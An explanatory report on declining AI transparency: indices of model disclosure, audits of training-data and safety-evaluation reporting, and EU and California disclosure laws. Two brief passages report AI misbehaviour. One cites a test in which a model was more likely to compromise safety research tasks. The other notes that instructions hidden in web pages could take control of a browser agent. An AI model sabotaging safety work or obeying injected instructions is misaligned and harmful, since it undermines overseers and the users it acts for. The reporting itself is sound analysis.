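Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results, in which the average score fell from 58 to 41. Most of that fall came from changes in which developers took part. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged about 22.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average |
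|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 |

For the same seven companies, reporting in the same way, the average score barely changed. Five of them lost points, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset those losses.

The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and nine stayed the same. The team made several of them stricter. Developers could previously earn a point by describing a model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now they have to say which abilities they specifically trained for. The team relaxed others by asking for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect, so nobody knows how the companies would have scored on the old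 indicators.

The 2024 rise also needs careful interpretation, even though the questions did not change that year. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which raised the 2024 average score by 14.2 points, from about 44 to 58. The public did learn from these disclosures, for instance about how much computation and energy Writer's model had taken. But some points were easy to earn. The average score for data labour rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because more companies stated that they hired no outside workers to produce data.

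The best evidence of a decline is information that companies disclosed for earlier models but not for later ones. For its Jurassic-2 model, AI21 reported about 6 × 10²³ calculations in training, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It reported none of these for Jamba 1.6 and instead pointed to its cloud providers' environmental programmes. It also stopped disclosing how much data it had used. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

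One of the listed withdrawals is more doubtful. Meta had earlier disclosed that it used 16,000 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips, so Wan and colleagues count this as a partial step back. But chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating total computation.

The older figures are still public, but outsiders can no longer compare them with figures for the newer models. These cases support the claim that several leading companies disclosed less about their 2025 models than about earlier ones, though the 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much less.

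### The critics and the changes since 2023

The most detailed criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, appeared on EleutherAI's blog in the same month as the index's first edition. In it, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They had worked on the research model BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that did, and they thought it deserved a score of 85 rather than the 53 it received.

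The critics objected most strongly to the index weighting every indicator equally. By their corrected count, releasing both the model weights and the training data earned only three points out of 100. Their first count had missed the point for weights. The index's creators replied that developers who release weights also earn points on five related indicators, such as keeping a change log. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released, had earned all five. GPT-4 scored 48, close to BLOOMZ, although in the critics' view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

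The critics also found a bias towards companies that run a hosted service. More than ten indicators made little sense for a research model, such as the share of applications in each market sector. A group that posts its weights for anyone to download cannot know this. Another complaint concerned questions about user data. The index team replied that any developer would get the point if it disclosed that it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to anticipate and deny everything. Bommasani and colleagues later defended the demand for explicit statements because it lets anyone repeat the scoring. That is a real advantage, but it also means that some developers miss a point only because they did not think to make the statement.

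Critics at EleutherAI predicted that companies would hire staff to write useless documents that satisfy the checklist. IBM's 2025 report partly fits that prediction, since almost every answer copies the format of the index team's sample answers. But IBM also disclosed substantive information about its costs, energy use and licensed data sources, and released its training code. The critics underestimated how much a company would have to reveal to get a very high score. Their warning better describes companies with middling scores, which earn many of their points from usage policies and similar documents.

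The team has since changed a good deal:

- From 2024, companies could write their own reports, which made it less likely that the team would miss a published fact.
- The 2025 edition includes only companies, and Wan and colleagues state plainly that companies are what it measures.
- A developer that lacks some piece of information can now earn the point by naming whoever holds it. The critics had complained that the energy question penalised small developers who rent their computers.
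- To count as repeatable, a test now needs published code and prompts.
- The team now reports how much scores rise after companies respond, as the critics had asked.
- Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, reviewed the 2025 indicators.

The index still counts every indicator equally, and releasing a model's weights still earns a single point. Limiting the index to companies solved the problem of irrelevant questions, but it also rules out nonprofits such as Ai2, which no edition has scored. The 2025 table therefore has no fully open release to compare with the companies' scores.

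### Effects on companies

The index has led some companies to publish more. Every company in the 2024 edition disclosed something new, and AI21 produced its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. Some companies told the team that they took part because customers had asked about their transparency. Others set up internal procedures for answering the questions. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed such measures, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the index.

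It is hard to tell whether the ranking causes developers to disclose more or whether asking them is enough. Honig and Weaver could compare aid donors before and after the Aid Transparency Index included them. The 2024 edition allows a rougher comparison. The eight developers it had scored before averaged about 58, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5. An earlier public score seems to have made little difference, while the direct request drew new disclosures from both groups. But all 14 had volunteered, so the comparison is weak evidence about companies that refuse.

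The share of companies that agreed to report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Mistral stopped writing its own report, and its score dropped from 55 to 18, although it had also switched its main model from downloadable to closed. The index relies on companies caring how they look to researchers and customers, and fewer of them now seem to think reporting is worth the work.

### DeepSeek-R1 under four measures

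DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence and described the model in a detailed paper, but it did not release the training data or complete training code. The last row of the table is the published score. The other three rows are estimates based on each measure's rules, so an official assessor might reach different results.

| Measure | Result for DeepSeek-R1 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
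| G7 labels | Open Weights AI | Open source licence, but no training data or full training code |
| Model Openness Framework | No class, or Class III on a lenient reading | No separate data card |
| European Open Source AI Index | About 5 to 7 points out of 12 | Weights and papers count in its favour, missing data and code against it |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 32 out of 100 | Most indicators concern inputs, testing and company conduct |

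The Open Weights AI label requires no documents, so DeepSeek's thin account of the data doesn't count against it. Under the Model Openness Framework, the same gap can keep a model from qualifying for a class, and tables of results in a paper would not meet the requirement for raw evaluation outputs. In the European index, a missing datasheet lowers the score by at most one point, and DeepSeek makes up for it with its weights, its preprint and a paper in *Nature*.

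R1 gets its worst result on the Foundation Model Transparency Index because the index covers much more than the release. DeepSeek scored zero on 24 indicators about usage, impact, monitoring after release and safeguards for products others build on the model. It can't monitor the copies people download, but it also runs its own chat app and API and could have published figures for those.

OpenAI's o3 scored 35 on the same index, three points more than R1, although nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its weights. OpenAI earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards, while DeepSeek earned one for each. DeepSeek earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, and OpenAI earned none. R1 is far more useful to researchers who want to run new safety tests, but OpenAI discloses more about what it tested before release.

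## Audits of training-data disclosure

Companies disclose least about their training data, and a company's total score doesn't show which facts are missing or when the company stopped disclosing them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined individual releases by applying 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index to 41 entries from 17 families of language models. An entry is one release, or several versions that the developer documented together.

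Fifteen of the indicators cover how the developer acquired and processed its data and what the data contained. The others cover computing power, training methods, any earlier model the new one was built from, and overlap between the training data and the tests. Islam and Zaman counted only information about pretraining, the main round of training, so a good description of the data for later fine-tuning did not count.

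The 27 entries that offered weights but little of the data or code averaged 5.2 points out of 24. The 14 open source entries, which also offered training code and either the data or enough information to reconstruct it, averaged 16.1. The lowest score among the open source entries was 14, and the highest in the other group was 10.

About half of this gap comes from six indicators that favour the open source group almost automatically. Two of them, on training code and on whether outsiders could obtain the same data, closely match the group's definition. The other four concern users' data and licensed data, and a developer can earn those points by stating that it used neither. Research projects without customers probably earned most of their points on these four that way.

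The results for single indicators are more informative:

| What the developer had to disclose | Weights but little data or code (27) | Open source (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| All methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each subject or type of site | 0 | 3 |
| Computation in the final training run | 0 | 2 |
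| Overlap with every ability test | 0 | 0 |
| A named outsider with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually disclose how much data they used, but seldom what it contained. Some zeros in the open source column matter less than they appear to. Anyone can download OLMo 3's training data, yet the model earned no point for outside access, apparently because the rule requires the developer to name an independent party that has the data. Researchers can also count the languages in a public dataset themselves, but not in a secret one.

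### Gains and losses between releases

Islam and Zaman also made 24 comparisons between successive releases within ten model families. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17 for disclosure, but they earned some of their points on different items. OLMo 3 gained three points on its web crawling, the mix of subjects in its data, and its training hardware. It lost three on total computation, the provider of the computers, and the models it was derived from. The OLMo 3 documents are more useful to a researcher who studies training data, but may be less useful to one who wants to estimate the cost of training.

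A rising total can be misleading too. Meta named seven sources for Llama 1 and gave each one's share of the data, from 67 per cent for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 2 per cent for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It named none for Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, it explained its filtering again but divided the data only into four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge. The three models scored 10, 6 and 8 respectively, so Llama 3.1 looks like a partial recovery, although outsiders still could not tell which sources Meta had used.

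A company could lose a point without withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman gave credit for earlier documents only if the developer said that they still applied. They also gave no credit for partial answers. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, but got no credit for the figure because it didn't explain how it had measured this. The figure still shows that the model was well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

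The scoring is less reliable than that of the full index. ChatGPT gathered the evidence and proposed every score. Both authors checked every score, but the second worked from the existing records, so nobody knows how often two independent readers would agree. The sample also leaves out closed models such as GPT-6 and nearly all models without a technical report, which are probably the worst documented. Older releases have had more time to accumulate documents, which could make newer ones look worse.

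A few different decisions could easily change the count of 11 falls and six rises. The broader finding, that developers often drop facts they used to disclose, is more secure because it is based on 38 lost points across the 24 comparisons.

### Counts across Hugging Face

Reading documents closely is slow, so other researchers have counted disclosures across Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used paid annotators to label 2,875 of its most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The table shows the share of downloads by whether the developer had disclosed the model's training data, with some smaller categories omitted.

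| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, not of models. Most early downloads were of small models used to classify or search text or images, and people later moved towards models that generate them. The share could therefore have halved without any developer becoming more secretive. The study also overstates its case by treating models with disclosed data as meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code.

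Automated counts, such as the Queen's University search of Hugging Face metadata for named training datasets, cover far more models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Liang and colleagues, which found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card. Pepe and colleagues (2026) tracked documentation on Hugging Face over time and, according to Islam and Zaman, found persistent gaps in information on datasets, bias, licences and terms of use.

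Site-wide percentages mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which Jones and colleagues graded model cards from 0 to 5 and found that cards for the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than those for the 1,000 least-downloaded.

A program can check every model page on Hugging Face, apply the same rule each time and repeat the count every month. But it searches only certain fields, so it records no disclosure for a developer that describes its data in a separate paper and gives full credit to one that tags a single dataset out of fifty. These counts are useful for tracking disclosure habits across a large community, but much less useful for studying the few companies that build frontier models, because most of them don't post those models on the site.

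### Overlap between training data and tests

Outsiders need information about training data partly to interpret test scores. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 200 of the questions were in its training data. If it answered all 200 correctly, it got 600 of the other 800, so its score on unfamiliar questions is 75 per cent, not 80. Safety tests can have the same problem. A model trained on a well-known list of dangerous requests and the approved refusals might refuse everything on the list but still answer a new request of the same kind.

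The usual way to detect overlap is to break each test question into short runs of words and search the training data for them. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 with runs of eight words or word pieces, and published results for its main tests. Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 no point because the rule requires a figure for every test of the model's abilities, which none of the 41 entries provided. Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask only that developers publish either the training data or statistics on the overlap.

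Publishing the data is better for outsiders because they can then check it for tests the developer never considered, including those created after the model was trained. They can also choose how to search. A search for exact wording misses paraphrased or translated questions, while a looser search also catches common phrases that don't give away any answers. A percentage from the developer means little unless it explains how it chose its search method.

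### The EU's public summary

In the European Union, companies no longer have a free choice about whether to describe their data. The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model there, open source or not, to publish a summary of its training content. The form they must use is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three parts:

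- General information: the company, the model, the types of data, the approximate amount of each, and the date of the latest data
- Sources: public datasets, private and licensed datasets, websites the company crawled, data from its own users, and data produced by other AI models
- Processing: how the company respects copyright holders who opt out, and how it removes illegal content

In the summary, companies must name their crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of crawled domains by the amount of content taken. They can say less about licensed data. They report the amount of data only in broad bands, a compromise that Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it requires much less detail than the data information requirement in the Open Source AI Definition.

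The duty to publish a training-data summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, companies must publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the day it goes on sale in the EU.

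Leading companies ignored the duty to publish training-data summaries for months. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found five summaries. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. The count rose to 39 within a week of enforcement beginning, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's running list has since reached 80. Some of this growth comes from new models and better searching, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered. Even Mistral, whose policy is not to discuss its training datasets, now has a summary for Mistral Large 3.

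The lab's researchers grade each summary against up to 242 criteria. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
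| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Small European developers hold most of the top places, so the effort of filling in the form can't explain why the largest companies got low grades.

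The lab's August review gives the reasons for those grades. No company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said that they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether it did. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. A precise date would let people who test models write questions about later events and be confident that the answers were not in the training data.

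The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol. This list is preliminary, and a company may not need a separate summary for a model that it derived from another. The list also includes IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, although IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with an earlier Granite model. IBM may have published much of the same information elsewhere, but someone who relied only on the legal form would miss it and rate IBM below DeepSeek.

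Nobody outside the companies can verify the summaries. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, collected several and found that they came in five different formats, with no central register and no external check on any answer. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that laws of this kind also leave out the practices and reasoning behind a dataset. This criticism fits the EU form, where a company can report that it removes illegal content without saying how well its filter works.

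Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Enforcement is at an early stage, and a company that ignores the request gets a second one before it risks a fine for not answering.

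### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

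xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it forces companies to speak and destroys their trade secrets. A federal judge refused in early March to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge did not declare the law constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general replied that the law merely requires facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected the appeal court's decision before the end of 2026.

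Courts judge laws that compel speech more or less strictly depending on the type of speech. The standard chosen in this decision may shape how judges treat other AI transparency laws, according to an analysis in Lawfare. A strict standard could make it harder to require companies to publish safety information.

For now, companies must comply with the California law. CAIDP says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to do so, but the Dublin lab grades only the European summaries, so there is less evidence about the quality of what companies post for California.

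### Reasons for withholding data

Companies have several reasons to keep training data secret. Each justifies withholding some things but not others.

**Copyright.** A developer that trained on copyrighted books often has no right to republish them, which is a good reason to withhold the text but a poor reason not to name the source. Naming it may invite a lawsuit, which is expensive to defend even for a company that did nothing wrong. But the EU requires summaries of training data partly so that copyright holders can find out whether they have a claim. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), by an adviser to the EU's highest court, considered a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google. It treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A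 list of crawled domains could supply such evidence, at least for sites large enough to be on it.

Privacy is a reason not to publish training data in bulk, because web pages and users' conversations contain personal information that would become easier to find. This doesn't apply to totals, the share of each language or lists of large websites. Secrecy also protects people less than it seems to, because researchers have extracted personal information from models by prompting them. Someone whose medical history is in a secret dataset still faces that risk and has no way to find out about it.

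xAI, which is suing California's attorney general over the state's training data law, objects to disclosure on competitive grounds. It says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument is most convincing for how a company filters and mixes its data, which rivals could copy. It is less convincing for the main sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the big developers all draw on more or less the same public data and would publish nearly identical lists of domains. Since suing, xAI has also published a European summary for Grok 4.5. The summary is vague, but its publication makes it harder to believe that any public summary would destroy the company's secrets.

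**Hazardous content.** A list of the documents a developer filtered out as useful for making bioweapons would help anyone trying to make one. This is a strong reason to withhold a small part of the data and the filter's exact output. The developer could still disclose how much it removed, how it tested the filter and how often the filter missed hazardous documents. OpenAI gave none of these figures in its account of the filtering for gpt-oss.

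These reasons make a reasonable case against requiring every company to publish its full training data, but they do little to justify the omissions that the audits found most often, such as the mix of languages, the main sources and the overlap with tests.

### Search tools and trusted inspectors

A developer could also let outsiders query its data without releasing it. It could offer a search tool like Ai2's OlmoTrace, or use Data Portraits, a method by Marone and Van Durme (2023) that lets people check whether a given text was in a corpus. They could look for a book they wrote, for example, or for test questions they use in research.

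Membership checks work only for people who already have the text they are looking for. They can't reveal what share of the data is in Swahili, or which websites supplied most of it. A developer that built a tool for running these checks on secret data could leave out an embarrassing source, and users would struggle to notice. A stalker might also use the tool to confirm a guess at somebody's address. Limits on the number and type of searches would reduce this risk but also make large audits harder.

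A trusted inspector, such as a university team or a government body, could sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the data on the developer's premises and publish only its conclusions. It could measure how much the data overlaps with a test whose questions are secret, which a public search tool can't do without exposing the questions. It could also sample what a safety filter removed and report the filter's error rate without releasing the documents. The inspector would still need evidence that the developer had trained on the data it was shown, and the public would need to know who chose and paid the inspector.

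Giving an independent party direct access to the training data would address most of the objections about copyright, privacy, competition and hazardous content, but developers have hardly used this option. Islam and Zaman gave a point to any entry that named at least one such party, and none of the 41 entries did.

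## Audits of safety-evaluation reports

Frontier developers publish long system cards full of safety-test results, but readers can learn little from a score alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. That is more than twice the human expert average of 0.221, though it would look middling without that comparison. Readers also need to know which version of the model the testers used and how hard they tried to get a good score out of it.

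### The parts of a safety disclosure

The table breaks a safety disclosure into eight parts and applies them to another result in the same card, from a test of RNA sequence design. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users.

| Part | What Anthropic disclosed about the RNA test |
|---|---|
| Risk | Development of a new biological weapon, for which designing sequences can be an early step |
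| Model version and safeguards | Final version of Mythos 5.1 |
| Task and prompts | Learn from a small set of scored RNA sequences, predict the scores of others, then design new high-scoring ones |
| Effort | Two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one million tokens, eight attempts |
| Baseline | 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, told to spend at most two to three hours |
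| Threshold | Two levels: an average above the 75th percentile of the people, and an average above the best person |
| Who ran it | Anthropic ran the model, and its partner Dyno Therapeutics graded the answers by the rubric it uses for people |
| What is missing | The exact prompt, an example sequence, and the score that would have changed Anthropic's conclusion |

Mythos 5.1 passed the first level on both prediction and design. Its predictions also beat the 90th percentile of human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US job market on this kind of task.

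Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The RNA test is the best-documented result in this part of the card, but it had little influence on the decision. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" and relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and found its ideas unoriginal and its plans too optimistic. There were few of these experts, and they disagreed. Two chemists thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4.

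The testing effort is also hard to judge. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Because the time, tokens and reports all changed at once, outsiders can't tell whether a larger budget alone would have raised the score.

It is less clear which version of the model scored 0.58 in virology. On page 15, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version. On page 17, it says several scores on tests of this type came from an earlier version without safeguards because the final version tended to refuse, but it doesn't identify those scores. The version matters because a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

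Readers also need to know who did the testing and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar list into a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation (how the testers drew out the model's abilities), the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

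A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. On thresholds, for example, a report gets half a point for explaining whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To get a full point, it must also state which specific scores would count as such evidence and whether the developer chose them before running the test.

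Only information in the report itself counts. A developer that uses a published test loses points for leaving out the human scores, even if anyone could look them up in the original paper. This rule is strict, but it gives readers all the evidence in one place.

STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a report on a badly flawed test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and not the kind of expert testing that was decisive for Mythos 5.1.

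Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies could then object. On its best-reported test, each company at least partly met this many of the criteria that applied:

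- OpenAI: 11 of 20
- Anthropic: 11 of 23
- Google: 5 of 19

The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were each partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so most others from that time were probably worse.

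An omission in a safety-evaluation report can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers had both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The makers published their recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but readers still needed a warning that the easier format might hide a difference.

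Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder format of the test. Even so, the results look much more serious when compared with the human scores than they do as a modest improvement on the last Gemini.

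Anthropic's 2026 card includes much of what these reports lacked, such as time and token budgets for the RNA test. It still gives no example from that test and does not specify what result would have reversed the decision about expert-level help.

### The EvalEval review

STREAM covers rare but catastrophic risks. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, reviewed reporting on more everyday harms. Its paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

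A report scored 0 on a subject if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Reports from developers averaged 0.77, and those from outsiders averaged 2.64.

The study's design explains part of this gap. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, but Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so those studies could rarely score zero. The gap still shows that outsiders who test for these harms usually describe their work well, but not that they can supply everything that developers leave out. Only developers know what they paid their data workers, for instance, and just 8 per cent of their reports covered labour at all.

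Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The bias score declined less steadily, falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rebounding to 1.09 in the next. A single quarter often includes only a dozen or so models.

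In ten interviews, people from companies and nonprofits that build models gave some of the reasons. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said the company played down bias because of the political climate. A lack of reliable methods also holds back developers who would like to report more on labour and privacy.

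### The AI Agent Index

An AI agent is a product that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, for instance by browsing websites or editing files. Tests of the model alone can miss dangers that come from the tools, memory and permissions the product adds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only information about the agent itself. It recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025.

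They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17 per cent. Among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty, or 56 per cent. More specifically:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.
- Nine had published benchmark results for their abilities.
- Four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

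Disclosure was no better for the agents that needed the least supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy and that developers disclosed any agent safety evaluations for only four of them. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users little opportunity to intervene during a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, though security researchers had shown that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of it.

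An empty entry means only that the team found nothing public. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 replied substantively, so some companies may have run tests that it didn't find. Customers can't use an unpublished test to decide whether to give an agent access to their email.

The index team also did not test the agents or judge the quality of the evaluations they found. Each member answered the same type of question for every agent, as the later reviewers of open government data did, and a second person checked each answer. The two disagreed on only 37 of 1,350 entries. High agreement is easier to reach on whether information exists than on whether it is any good.

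### Audits of system cards

Counting the subjects a model card covers is quick but shallow. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical subjects in over 90 per cent of them, while subjects critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although it shows only that the documentation is complete.

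A close reading can find problems that a count would miss. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

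The analysis also compared the card's headlines with the evidence beneath them. In tests by a British government institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this result, but under a headline the researchers considered reassuring. Anthropic would have received full credit for this disclosure on a checklist. Simula's approach relies on the researchers' judgement of what deserved emphasis, so other readers might reasonably disagree.

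Within two days of publishing the card, Anthropic corrected several figures that named Mythos instead of Fable and changed the effort setting reported for one result from "max" to "high". It listed these corrections at the front of the card, which is good practice. Auditors still need to save the copy they grade, because the model version and effort setting are among the facts they are checking.

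### Late and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a system card for the model, despite its promises to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Reed and colleagues graded a version of the report that came out on 27 June, three months after the launch. A late report still helps researchers, but customers will already have used the model for months without it.

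More recent disputes are about whether an existing system card covers a new product. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post by independent researchers, argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky tasks and had no published safety tests. The researchers later added that Pro is probably the same model using more computing power per answer, and that OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since o3-pro.

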